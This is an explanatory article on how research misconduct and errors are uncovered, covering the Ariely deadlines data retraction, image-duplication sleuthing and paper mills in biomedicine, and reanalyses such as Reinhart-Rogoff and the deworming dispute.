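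The replication itself might have been at fault. It was computerized, paid twice as much and took place more than 20 years after the original. Fewer than half of the participants finished all three tasks, whereas the original paper implied that everybody had. But people who did well on one text also did well on the others, which suggests that the new data were not just noise. Hyndman and Bisin had chosen the size of their study to detect effects like those in the original data, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from deadlines but was very unlikely to have missed one that nearly doubled the number of corrections.

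Their June 2024 draft included an analysis of the 2006 file. The journal's editors asked them to get Ariely's permission to publish it, and he refused, arguing among other things that the files might not contain the actual data. The replication, published on 15 July 2026, therefore left out the analysis and mentioned the refusal in a footnote. The footnote prompted the Data Colada team to go back to the files.

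### Four red flags

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published their analysis of Study 2 in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* on 31 August 2026. They first checked whether they had the right file. It reproduced all nine averages and standard errors in the published figure, so it is hard to argue that the file was unrelated to the paper, but it did not reproduce all the F statistics. The team then found a 2001 working paper with the same F statistics but some different averages, and concluded that the authors had changed the averages and forgotten to update the rest.

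The first warning sign was the size of the effect. Cohen's d was 2.5, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 2.5 standard deviations. Men and women differ in height by only about 1.8. At a d of 2.5, a randomly chosen person with weekly deadlines would make more corrections than a randomly chosen person with a final deadline about 96% of the time. Small studies can exaggerate effects by luck, but even with 20 people per group, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 3.3. Effects this large do occur in psychology, mostly when researchers check something obvious, such as whether participants noticed the instructions, but they are very rare in a noisy task like proofreading.

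The second red flag was duplication. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had an exact twin, who had made the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart, so S1 matched S11, for example. The other two groups had no such twins. Somebody who copied ten rows, pasted them below and changed one pair would get this pattern.

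The team also checked whether measures that should be correlated were. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two measures are unrelated. People who enjoy a task usually also find it interesting, and people who are good at finding errors in one text should be good at finding them in the next. The team controlled for which deadlines each person had, so that the correlations would not just reflect differences between the groups. They also counted how many people gave a round number when asked how many minutes they had spent on each text.

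| Measure | File sent in 2006 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among five opinions of the task | −.29 to .18 | .63 to .92 |
| Correlations among corrections on the three texts | .03 to .27 | .74 to .90 |
| Correlations among time estimates for the three texts | .05 to .17 | .79 to .95 |
| Time estimates that were round numbers | 11.7% | 85% |

If participants had picked the last digit at random, about 10% of their estimates would have been round, which is close to the share in the 2006 file. But people estimating time say 20 or 30 minutes, not 17 or 32. Hyndman and Bisin had found the same thing in an unpublished analysis, using a slightly different count. Only 38 of the 180 estimates in the file ended in 0 or 5, compared with 145 of 162 in their first run.

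Some of these problems could have an innocent cause on their own. A copy-and-paste mistake could create twins. Sorting one column without the others could eliminate the correlations while leaving the overall averages unchanged. But neither accident would turn round numbers into precise ones, or make deadlines affect proofreading more than sex affects height. Simonsohn and colleagues say they could not come up with a benign explanation for all the problems, which together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

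### Thirteen grades

The second post, on 2 September, was about Study 1, which compared two sections of an MIT course for executives. One section had evenly spaced deadlines for three papers, and students in the other set their own. Simonsohn and colleagues wanted to know how the final grades were calculated from the five component grades in the spreadsheet. In the section with evenly spaced deadlines, everyone got 100 for participation, and the final grade was the average of the five components.

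The same rule gave the exact final grade for 36 of the 49 students who had set their own deadlines. The other 13 grades were off by whole numbers, such as 10 points up or 20 points down. Twelve of the 13 changes favored the claim that students who spread out their deadlines did better. The changes also canceled out, so the section's average stayed at 85.76. With the recalculated grades, students who had chosen to spread out their deadlines did significantly worse than those given evenly spaced ones, and the data no longer supported the paper's claim.

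The team dated the changes using the 2001 working paper, which did not yet make that claim. The working paper compared the two sections with a t-test, another standard test of a difference between averages, and reported a value of 2.92. The published paper reported 3.03. The recalculated grades give 2.92 and the spreadsheet grades give 3.03, so somebody must have changed the grades after the authors first submitted the paper. This is better evidence than an improbable pattern because the working paper independently confirms the original grades.

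### Who altered the data?

These analyses show that the data cannot be trusted, but they do not by themselves establish who altered the numbers, and Simonsohn and colleagues do not name a culprit. The spreadsheets' file properties list "Dan Ariely" as the person who last saved them, and the spreadsheets came from his email address, but neither fact shows who typed a particular number.

They sent their drafts to both authors on 20 July. Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering "convincing" and wrote that much or all of the data, and therefore the results, were false. He says he ran one early pilot study and helped revise the manuscript, but never had the data from the published studies. He also gave the team the reviews from 2001 that helped explain the altered grades. He still thinks people will accept binding deadlines to control themselves, because other studies support the idea. The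 replication also supports it. More than 90% of the participants who could set binding deadlines for the first two texts did so, although the deadlines did not improve their work.

Ariely did not answer the team's three emails. On 7 August, in a statement titled *An Update* (2026), he acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and wrote that he could not resolve the questions from his records or memory. In a video on 31 August, which Retraction Watch quotes, he said the data "cannot be trusted". He said he was not sure how this had happened and that it would take time to find out.

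The journal's editor, Simine Vazire, told Retraction Watch that Wertenbroch had asked for a retraction on 23 July, but according to the Data Colada post, both authors asked. The journal retracted the paper on the day of the second post, citing the replication and both analyses. Vazire said the failed replication alone would not have been grounds for a retraction or even an investigation.

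## How do image sleuths find problems in biomedical papers?

Much of the evidence in biomedical papers is pictures rather than numbers, so sleuths look for pictures that cannot show what their authors say they show. Most often, they find the same picture used twice with different labels.

### What the pictures show

The classic example is the western blot, which biologists use to check whether a sample contains a certain protein and roughly how much. They drive the sample's proteins through a gel with an electric current, and small proteins travel further than large ones. They transfer the proteins to a membrane, add antibodies that attach to the protein of interest, and photograph the result. Each sample has its own vertical lane, where the protein appears as a horizontal band. A darker, thicker band usually means more protein. The work often takes several days, as Shao, Lin and colleagues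 note in *GAN-Blot* (2026), so faking a blot saves a lot of effort.

Lanes can be compared only if each received the same amount of material, so biologists also measure a protein such as beta-actin, whose level should be about the same in every sample. If the actin bands match, a difference in the other protein is probably real. If an author reuses an actin strip from another experiment, readers can't use it to check that the lanes were loaded equally.

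Microscope images raise the same issue. Suppose one panel is labeled as untreated tumor cells and another as cells treated with a drug. If both show the same patch of cells, at least one label is wrong, and the paper has no picture for that condition. Coincidence is implausible because real samples differ in many small details, including specks and smudges in the background.

### The survey of 20,621 papers

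*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) is the best-known survey of the problem. It covers 20,621 papers containing the words "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Elisabeth Bik checked every paper's figures by eye on the publisher's website. When something seemed wrong, she adjusted the colors in her computer's ordinary image viewer. Her two co-authors then reviewed each suspected duplication independently, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did about 90% of the time.

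They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and sorted these papers by the most serious kind of duplication in each.

| Kind | What the sleuth sees | Papers | Likely cause, according to Bik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Identical panels that supposedly show different experiments | 230 (29%) | Most likely an honest mix-up, though an author may have reused a control instead of running it |
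| Repositioned | Two panels that overlap after a shift, rotation or reversal | 356 (46%) | Somewhat more likely to be misconduct, since it takes conscious effort |
| Altered | Copied bands, lanes or cells, or a patch that hides part of the image | 196 (25%) | Somewhat more likely to be misconduct, for the same reason |

Bik and colleagues also write in their abstract that at least half of the problematic papers had features "suggestive of deliberate manipulation", but they give no separate count for this. The altered group is only a quarter of the total, and adding the repositioned group brings it to 71%, so the claim depends on treating many of the repositioned images as suspicious. Some of those could be accidents. A biologist who takes two overlapping photographs of one slide and mislabels one will produce a repositioned duplicate without editing anything. Bik and colleagues acknowledge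 that they could not determine intent.

The 3.8% is not an estimate for all of biomedicine, because every paper in the sample mentioned western blots and about 40% came from a single journal, *PLoS One*. It is probably too low even for those papers. Bik and her colleagues compared images only within each paper, so they would have missed a picture reused from an earlier article, and nobody knows how many duplications Bik overlooked.

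The reported rate also depends heavily on what counts as a problem. An earlier study of 120 papers from three cancer journals reported duplications in 24.2%. Bik and colleagues checked 427 papers from the same journals and found problems in only 6.8%, largely because they did not count cases where authors showed the same experiment twice. Rates in later surveys also vary widely. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problems in 40% of the articles it examined on one type of stroke, and cites rates from 6.1% to more than 25% in other samples.

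Problems also clustered by author. For 559 problematic papers, Bik and colleagues checked other papers by the same first and last authors, and in 39% of cases they found at least one more with duplicated images. The clustering could reflect dishonesty or just a badly organized laboratory, but it explains why sleuths who find one bad figure usually go through the author's other papers.

The rate also varied between journals, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first to inspect images before publication. The screening may have worked, or authors with doctored images may have submitted their papers elsewhere.

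### Searching by eye and by software

Many sleuths still work much as Bik did. Mu Yang, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Grove (2026), in *Scientific sleuthing*, that she often just clicks on an image and enlarges it. She says she doesn't know much about the chemistry in some of the papers she checks, but she doesn't need to, because she is looking for repeated shapes. She once found the same graph, in different forms, in 72 papers that supposedly described different studies. Her reports since 2022 have led to more than 300 retractions. Her best-known reports are about Eliezer Masliah, a former head of neuroscience at the US National Institute on Aging, who had 32 retractions by November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026).

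Finding duplicated images by eye is difficult because a paper with 50 panels has 1,225 pairs to compare, and nobody can remember every image in the earlier literature. Imagetwin and Proofig are commercial programs that automate this search. Such software generally looks for distinctive patterns that recur in another image, even when they have been rotated or their contrast has been changed. It can also compare a new manuscript with published articles, which Bik and colleagues did not attempt. Springer Nature, *Science* and the American Society for Microbiology now use such software. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* argues that checking before publication takes much less staff time than correcting or retracting papers afterwards.

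A match is only a reason to look more closely. Authors may legitimately show the same control in two figures if both figures come from the same experiment, and someone has to read the methods to check whether they do.

### The Alzheimer's paper

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and Karen Ashe of the University of Minnesota and their colleagues published a paper in *Nature* about amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. They reported finding a previously unknown cluster of the protein, which they called amyloid beta star 56, in the brains of mice bred to develop similar symptoms. When they injected the purified cluster into young rats, the rats became much worse at remembering where a platform was hidden in a maze. By 2022 other scholars had cited the paper about 2,300 times.

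Researchers doubted Aβ\*56 long before anyone examined the images. Dennis Selkoe, a leading amyloid researcher at Harvard, reported in two 2008 papers that he could not find it in human tissue or fluids. Many others told Alzforum that they had tried and failed to replicate the findings, but most never published their attempts (*Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation*).

*Blots on a Field?* (Piller, 2022) describes how the image problems came to light. In December 2021, while looking into a different Alzheimer's project, Vanderbilt University neuroscientist Matthew Schrag searched PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. He found comments about duplicated bands in papers by Lesné, whom he had never heard of. He confirmed the duplications with software, checked Lesné's other papers, and eventually reached the one in *Nature*.

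To compare two sets of bands, Schrag matched their contrast and turned the background black. He colored one set red and the other green, then lined them up and merged them, which turned identical areas yellow. He then calculated how closely their brightness matched from point to point. One pair in the *Nature* paper had a correlation of 0.98. Genuine bands also correlate somewhat, since most are dark in the middle and fade toward the edges, but Schrag's comparison pair had a far lower correlation. The 0.98 pair did not show star 56 itself, but Selkoe also saw "very worrisome" signs of tampering in an image of the purified cluster.

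Schrag called his findings red flags rather than proof of misconduct, because he had not seen the original images. Piller, a reporter at *Science*, asked Bik and another image analyst, Jana Christopher, to check Schrag's findings. They warned that ordinary image processing could have caused some of the marks, but agreed with Schrag about the many duplicated images. Altogether, Schrag and Bik identified more than 20 suspect papers by Lesné, half of them about star 56.

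Ashe responded by posting parts of some original images on PubPeer. These lacked the cut marks that Schrag had noticed in the published versions, which suggested that the marks were harmless. But according to Schrag and Selkoe, the originals also showed that somebody had copied bands and pasted them nearby.

*Nature* took two more years to retract the paper. Ashe at first wanted to correct it. According to *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer’s paper containing doctored images*, she later wrote that several figures had clearly "been manipulated", that she had not known, and that she took ultimate responsibility as senior author. The *Retraction Note* (2024) lists splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and says that nobody could verify the data from the records. Lesné was the only author to object, though one other did not reply to the editors.

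Lesné resigned from the university in 2025, after it told journals about data problems in four more of his papers. But the university's review found no research misconduct related to the *Nature* paper, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). In July 2026 *Neurobiology of Aging* retracted another article because one of its figures duplicated an image from the *Nature* paper, according to its *Retraction notice* (2026).

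### Did it mislead the field?

Some scientists told Piller that the paper had done serious damage. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, pointed to wasted funding and to researchers who had used the results as a starting point. Piller reports that annual American funding for work on Alzheimer's and amyloid oligomers, a family of small clusters that includes star 56, rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021.

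Most of the specialists who wrote to Alzforum disagreed. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen thought the field would have developed the same way without Lesné's work, because many other papers had already pointed to oligomers. Ashe argued that genetics and mouse studies had made amyloid a drug target well before 2006, and that drug developers had mostly pursued the plaques rather than the form she studied. BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer’s therapies* (2022) also found that the therapies in development did not depend on star 56.

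Many of these specialists had built their careers on amyloid, so they had a reason to play down the damage. But other laboratories had found evidence for oligomers without Lesné's involvement, so the specialists' argument doesn't depend on their own authority. The funding figure is also weak evidence of harm, because it covers oligomer research in general. The harm is clearest for the laboratories that looked for star 56 and found nothing.

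Image analysis cannot settle whether star 56 exists. Ashe maintains that it does, and she has since published a paper claiming the same results as the 2006 experiments, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. But her own group had reported in 2019 that its earlier detection of star 56 in human spinal fluid might have been an artifact.

### Paper mills

In 2018 Christopher noticed a different pattern while screening manuscripts for a publisher. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* describes sets of papers whose blots supposedly came from unrelated experiments but had identical backgrounds and very similar bands. Somebody had apparently kept pasting the same stock of bands onto the same empty background. The papers' authors had no obvious connection, so checking one author's past work, as Schrag did with Lesné, would not have revealed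 the pattern.

The likely source was a paper mill, a business that produces low-quality or fabricated papers and sells them to researchers who need publications. Customers usually buy a place on the author list. *How to fight fake papers* notes that the price depends on the position and the journal's prestige.

Nobody knows how many papers come from mills. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites estimates that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports more than 400,000 suspected mill papers published over 20 years. After the publisher Wiley bought Hindawi, another publisher, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over two years and closed 19 journals. By comparison, a very productive sleuth like Yang has brought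 about a few hundred retractions.

Because mills work in bulk, they also leave traces in the text. Some fill in a template, changing only the technical terms from paper to paper. Others appear to copy existing text and run it through software that replaces words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers won't recognize it. The software also replaces technical terms that have no synonyms, so "fuzzy logic" becomes "fluffy rationale" and smartphones become "shrewd devices". The French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and his colleagues call these tortured phrases, and their Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for known examples. A tortured phrase suggests that no editor or reviewer read the paper carefully, but it doesn't prove that a mill wrote the paper, since an author might have used bad translation software.

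Reese Richardson and colleagues looked for the organizations behind such papers in a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*. *Confronting the inevitable* (Singer, 2025), a letter responding to the study, highlights their search for implausible ties between authors and editors. An editor who accepts one fake paper may have been fooled, but chance becomes a much less likely explanation if the editor keeps accepting them from the same group of authors.

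Richardson told Grove that most of the papers flagged for tortured phrases are still in the literature, and that some publishers have retracted 90% of theirs while others have retracted only a tiny percentage.

### Generated images

A search for duplicates works because the forger has reused something. If a program generates a new blot, there may be no original to find. Shao and colleagues built such a program to test how well people and software can recognize the blots it generates.

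Three experts, two of them molecular biologists, failed to identify 81% of the 75 synthetic blots as synthetic. But when they assessed specific features, they judged only 56% to be realistic in both bands and background. The 81% figure is based only on synthetic images, so it doesn't measure how well the experts could have sorted a mixture of real and synthetic ones.

Software did no better. Shao and colleagues tested six general detectors of AI-generated images on 360 synthetic blots that they had checked for plausibility, and each detector flagged fewer than 20% of them. The one that flagged the most synthetic blots also flagged about a third of the real laboratory blots, a higher rate than for the synthetic ones. Three of the others almost never flagged anything.

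Two detectors designed for western blots also performed poorly. One could separate real from fake images in its own test set but gave the new synthetic blots much the same scores as real ones, like a defense that works against old attacks but fails against a new one. The other had a median accuracy of 49.5% across 120 settings, where guessing would give 50%. Shao and colleagues also submitted a small set of synthetic blots to Imagetwin and Proofig, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. That trial was too small to give an error rate for either service. Developers may be able to improve their detectors by training them on the new images.

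Until they do, journals can ask authors for the original, uncropped images and the related laboratory records. A forger could invent those too, but would have to keep all of it consistent.

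## How do economists re-examine each other's results?

Economists often can't repeat a study from scratch, because a war debt or a change in the law happens only once, and new surveys and experiments are expensive. Critics therefore usually check whether the published result follows from the original data, as in the best-known case, which began as a term paper.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper on whether countries grow more slowly when their governments owe a lot. They grouped years by the ratio of public debt to GDP, a country's annual output. In 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% when it was between 30% and 90%, and −0.1% when it was above 90%.

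Governments were then arguing over spending cuts after the financial crisis, and politicians quoted the paper widely. The American congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth, according to Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

Michael Ash and Robert Pollin taught a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which every student had to replicate a published paper. Thomas Herndon chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper and could not reproduce its numbers from the data they had posted online. Pollin at first assumed that Herndon was wrong and took about a month to change his mind, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). After three requests from Herndon, Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Herndon,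 Ash and Pollin posted their critique 11 days later.

### How −0.1% became 2.2%

The spreadsheet formula mistakenly averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission affected the result for the group with debt above 90%. Belgium had spent 25 years in that group and grown by 2.6% a year on average. Austria and Denmark had never been in it, and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada were missing for another reason.

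Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. This removed 14 of the 110 country-years (one country in one year) with debt above 90%. New Zealand's growth in its four excluded years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. But they kept the American figures for the same period, when the economy shrank in three of the four years as the country demobilized. They did not mention the exclusions in the paper.

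The third problem was how to average. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's high-debt years, and then averaged the countries. Herndon and colleagues gave every country-year the same weight instead. If country c had n_c high-debt years with average growth g_c, and there were C such countries, the two averages are

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c g_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_c n_c\, g_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

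Britain had 19 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.4%. After the exclusions, New Zealand had only one, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. The first formula weights the two countries equally. Reinhart and Rogoff also miscopied New Zealand's −7.6% as −7.9%.

That left seven countries: Greece (2.9%), Ireland (2.4%), Italy (1.0%), Japan (0.7%), New Zealand (−7.9%), Britain (2.4%) and the United States (−2.0%). Their average is the published −0.1%. Without New Zealand, the average is 1.2%. With all 110 country-years weighted equally, it is 2.2%.

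Herndon and colleagues calculated the average for every combination of the three problems.

| Spreadsheet slip? | Years excluded? | Countries weighted equally? | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2.2% |
| Yes | No | No | 1.9% |
| No | Yes | No | 1.9% |
| No | No | Yes | 1.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.7% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0% |

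The copying error accounts for the last 0.1 points. Each problem alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points. Most of the drop comes from excluding years and weighting countries equally at the same time. The exclusions leave New Zealand with a single terrible year, and the equal weights give that year as much influence as all 19 of Britain's.

### Errors and disputed choices

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once. *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* calls it "regrettable" but denies that it significantly affects the paper's central message. A week later, in *Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they wrote that they "adamantly deny" the charges of selective exclusion and unconventional weighting.

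In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) recalculated the average themselves. Correcting the slip raised it to 0.3%, matching the critics' table. They also conceded that the postwar sample should have included New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949, and adding those raised the average to 1.0%.

Even New Zealand's bad year, 1951, was uncertain. Reinhart and Rogoff took the figure from a widely used international data set, which shows a boom in 1950 and a bust in 1951. New Zealand's own historical statistics show growth of 13.9% to 15.6% in 1951 and the bust a year later. With those statistics, the corrected average is 2.0%. The paper's most famous number therefore depended heavily on one country in one year, when its economy may have been booming.

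Weighting is more a matter of judgment. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013), Rogoff argues that weighting countries equally stops one country's peculiarities from dominating the average. It also allows for the fact that a country's growth in one year tends to resemble its growth the year before, so 19 British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Herndon and colleagues accept that this might justify giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but they see no argument for giving both the same. James Hamilton, an econometrician whom Reinhart and Rogoff quote, thought it "quite unjustified" to call their method deeply flawed. With all the years included, the choice of weights only moves the average from 2.2% to 1.9%.

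The exclusions are harder to defend. Rogoff says that he and Reinhart left out some postwar observations because they still had doubts about the data, and that the paper's longer sample, which goes back to the 1800s, used everything available. But Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, notes that this doesn't explain why they kept the American figures. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out more than 20 years of Spanish data in which debt was low and growth averaged about 6%. Those years would have helped their case, which makes deliberate cherry-picking less likely.

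Reinhart and Rogoff insist that they had always emphasized medians, which one extreme year affects much less than it affects averages. In their published postwar data, median growth was 2.9% just below the 90% debt line and 1.6% above it. With the New Zealand data included, the corrected medians are 2.9% and 2.5%, so the gap shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4. The gap between the critics' corrected averages is larger, with growth of 3.2% just below the line and 2.2% above it. But in the data since 1790, the gap between their averages is only 0.4 points, and from 2000 to 2009 countries above the line grew slightly faster than those just below it.

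The reanalysis therefore refuted the claim that average growth collapses when debt passes 90% of GDP, but not the claim that high debt and slow growth tend to go together. It also could not show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt, since a recession reduces tax revenue and pushes up debt. Reinhart and Rogoff reply that periods of high debt last 23 years on average, too long for recessions alone to explain. The case ended in a correction, not a retraction, as Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) noted.

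### The deworming dispute

The economist Angus Deaton was unimpressed by the critics' method. Pollin quotes him as saying that anyone who works through a paper equation by equation and tries a range of weights will eventually find something that changes. That danger is real, though Deaton was not neutral, because Ash had earlier published a critique of one of his papers.

The table above is a good answer to him in this case. Everyone agrees the spreadsheet slip was a mistake. Once it is corrected, the two disputed choices can be combined in four ways, which give averages of 2.2%, 1.9%, 1.9% and 0.3%. Only the original authors' combination, at 0.3%, shows anything like a collapse. Readers could not have known this if Herndon and colleagues had reported only one convenient alternative.

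Other reanalyses are harder to judge. In *Worms* (2004), Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied 75 primary schools in western Kenya where many children had intestinal worms. One group of schools received deworming drugs from 1998, a second from 1999 and a third later. Miguel and Kremer reported that the program reduced absence at treated schools by a quarter. It also seemed to help untreated children, even at neighboring schools, because fewer children were spreading worms. The study became a leading argument for mass deworming.

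In 2015 a group of epidemiologists published two reanalyses in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, using data and code that Miguel and Kremer had given them. In the first, Aiken, Davey and colleagues reran the original analysis and found coding errors. After correcting these, they still found better attendance at treated schools, but little evidence that attendance had improved at neighboring schools. Miguel, Kremer and Joan Hamory Hicks accepted that the original code had miscounted schools between 3 and 6 kilometers away, but argued that the benefit to closer schools remained.

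In the second, Davey, Aiken and colleagues analyzed the experiment as they would a medical trial. The evidence for better attendance was weak in each year separately but strong when they combined the two years. They did not trust the combined result and concluded that the study provided some evidence of better attendance, but with a high risk of bias. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied that splitting the data by year greatly reduced its power to detect an effect. They also objected that the reanalysis counted some schools as treated before the drugs had arrived.

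Both sides could check the code to see that schools had been miscounted. The other disagreement was about which comparison was fair, and more calculations with the same data could not settle it. An epidemiologist who worries about bias may prefer the cautious analysis even if it misses a real effect, while an economist may see no reason to discard so much information.

### Replicators have choices too

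The same problem arises when critics collect new data. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019), by the psychologists Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien, argues that replicators can easily make a real effect disappear. Their example is a dispute over whether people are more likely to vote if a survey asks them about "being a voter" rather than about "voting". Other researchers had reported that they could not replicate the effect. Bryan and his co-authors argued that choices in the design and analysis of the replication had hidden it.

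Replicators may also have a motive to make such choices. According to *Replication games* (Brodeur, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), most journals won't publish a replication unless it refutes an influential paper. Researchers commonly guard against this kind of bias with preregistration, which means publishing their plan before they see the data. But Bryan and his co-authors think this isn't enough, because a replicator can commit in advance to a test that is unlikely to find the effect. Bryan had a stake in defending the voting effect, which he had helped discover, but the objection applies to critics in general.

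One response is to report every reasonable analysis, as Herndon and colleagues did on a small scale. Specification curve analysis can automate this by running all the reasonable combinations of choices and showing how often the result holds. Readers can then see a single unfavorable analysis among many favorable ones, or the reverse. Someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable, and the deworming dispute suggests that two competent groups may disagree. It also helps to let the original authors respond before publication, since they may spot an unfair test, and to have several teams work independently.

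People who attack machine learning defenses don't face this objection, because one successful permitted attack refutes the claim, however many others failed. Economists don't claim that a result survives every conceivable analysis, so one analysis in which the result disappears is little evidence against it.

### Replication games

The Institute for Replication tries to make reanalysis routine and to limit critics' freedom by giving them common procedures. Its main tool is the replication game, a one-day event where small teams each check one paper. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa held the first in Oslo in October 2022. He expected a handful of people, but 70 signed up. By late 2025 the Institute had organized 80 games with more than 3,500 researchers. Edward Miguel, who co-wrote the deworming study, was one of the Institute's co-directors in 2023.

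Organizers put people from the same subfield into teams of three to five. About three weeks before the event, they send each team a shortlist of papers, five on average. The team chooses one, reads it, looks through its data and code, and plans its checks. Brodeur and colleagues give the example of an imaginary paper that studies a Texas policy by comparing the state with its neighbors. A team might rerun the analysis with different control variables, add states to the comparison, or use data from a longer period.

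Although the events last one day, teams in the Institute's large study spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, and the time varied enormously. After the event, teams write a report using a standard template, and the Institute reviews it, mainly for tone and structure. The Institute contacts the original authors only after this review, so that they don't spend weeks worrying about an unfinished check. It publishes the report together with any reply. Critics who fear for their careers may stay anonymous. At events with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where staff checked their colleagues' work, the Institute assigned papers at random and did not let people check studies by their friends or direct supervisors.

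About 95% of the authors responded. Of those, 30% wrote a formal reply and 59% gave informal comments. About two-thirds of the critics said that contact with the authors had improved their report, for example by clarifying a variable or supplying missing data. Some disagreement remained for only 23% of the articles. These exchanges were far more cordial than the debt or deworming disputes, probably in part because most of the teams writing the reports had not set out to refute anything.

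The games don't always run well. *Replication Games: My retrospective*, a participant's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two bad experiences. The participant withdrew from the first team because it planned to use software the participant didn't know and still hadn't settled on a paper as the event approached. On the second team, one member was very well prepared, one was unprepared, one had joined too late to prepare and one never came. Halfway through the day, they learned that a team nearby had the same paper and had made exactly the same change to the analysis, so much of the work was redundant.

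The participant blames free-riding, since strangers who may never work together again have little reason to finish an unpaid report. The participant suggests reserving some events for teams that have completed good replications, but warns that such rewards could tempt people to attack a famous paper unfairly. An organizer replied that much of the criticism was true and that he was testing a follow-up meeting about a week after each event. This is one person's account, though people on other teams reported similar problems. The participant later decided to try a third game.

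### What 110 reanalyses found

In April 2026 the Institute published its first large set of results in *Nature*. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covers 110 articles (79 in economics and 31 in political science) published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible. For the rest, the code or data were incomplete, or the code did not run or gave different results.

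The teams then changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Overall, 72% of the estimates that had been statistically significant stayed significant and in the same direction. The share depended on what the teams changed.

| What the team changed | Significant estimates that held up |
|---|---|
| The outcome (for example, grouping it into categories) | 45% |
| The sample (for example, leaving out extreme cases) | 64% |
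| The method for calculating the margin of error | 74% |
| The weights | 74% |
| The method of estimation | 76% |
| The control variables | 78% |
| The measure of the main cause | 78% |
| The data (for example, using a later survey) | 87% |

The figures for the weights and the outcome are the least certain because they come from only 66 and 96 estimates. The new data often came from a later round of the same survey or a similar source, so the figure for new data does not mean that 87% of economics would replicate in new experiments.

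The size of the effects changed much less than their significance. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the original. An estimate can lose significance while barely changing in size if its margin of error grows a little or if it was only just significant before. The published results bunched just above the usual threshold for significance, while the reanalyses did not. The *Nature* paper describes this as strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be more likely to be published. If authors or journals favor results that barely reach significance, many of those results will lose it after even a small change.

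The average article lost significance in 29% of the tests, and only three articles lost every significant result. Abel Brodeur, Derek Mikola, Nikolai Cook and Lenka Fiala, who led the project, write in *Behind the Paper* that reports are rarely all positive or all negative. Some reports have led authors to correct their published work.

More experienced teams found lower robustness. To study this, the Institute asked six independent groups of analysts to examine the same database, each using its own measure of experience. The pattern was clearest for coding experience, and the *Nature* paper suggests that skilled people are better at spotting fragile results. Experienced teams were less likely to say they had chosen a paper because they doubted it, which counts against the explanation that they deliberately picked weak papers. But the pattern could also arise because experts are better at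 finding the one analysis that breaks a result.

Teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some were serious, such as data sets with many duplicated observations and, in at least one study, wrong labels for who had received the treatment. The true share is probably higher, because only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that prepared it for analysis. Most teams therefore could not check the preparation stage, where an error could go undetected by every other test.

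The sample also favored the authors. All 12 journals required them to share data and code, and most had a data editor. The Institute did not choose the articles at random, and those with publicly available data were overrepresented. Several earlier studies in economics had found much lower rates of reproducibility. The *Nature* paper therefore treats its 85% as a possible upper limit. *Growth in a Time of Debt* would not have qualified even if it had been recent enough, because in 2010 its journal had no data-posting requirement for short conference papers.

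## What happens when rival researchers design a test together?

The deworming dispute stalled because economists and epidemiologists could not agree on which comparison was fair. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals argue about what is fair before there are any results to defend.

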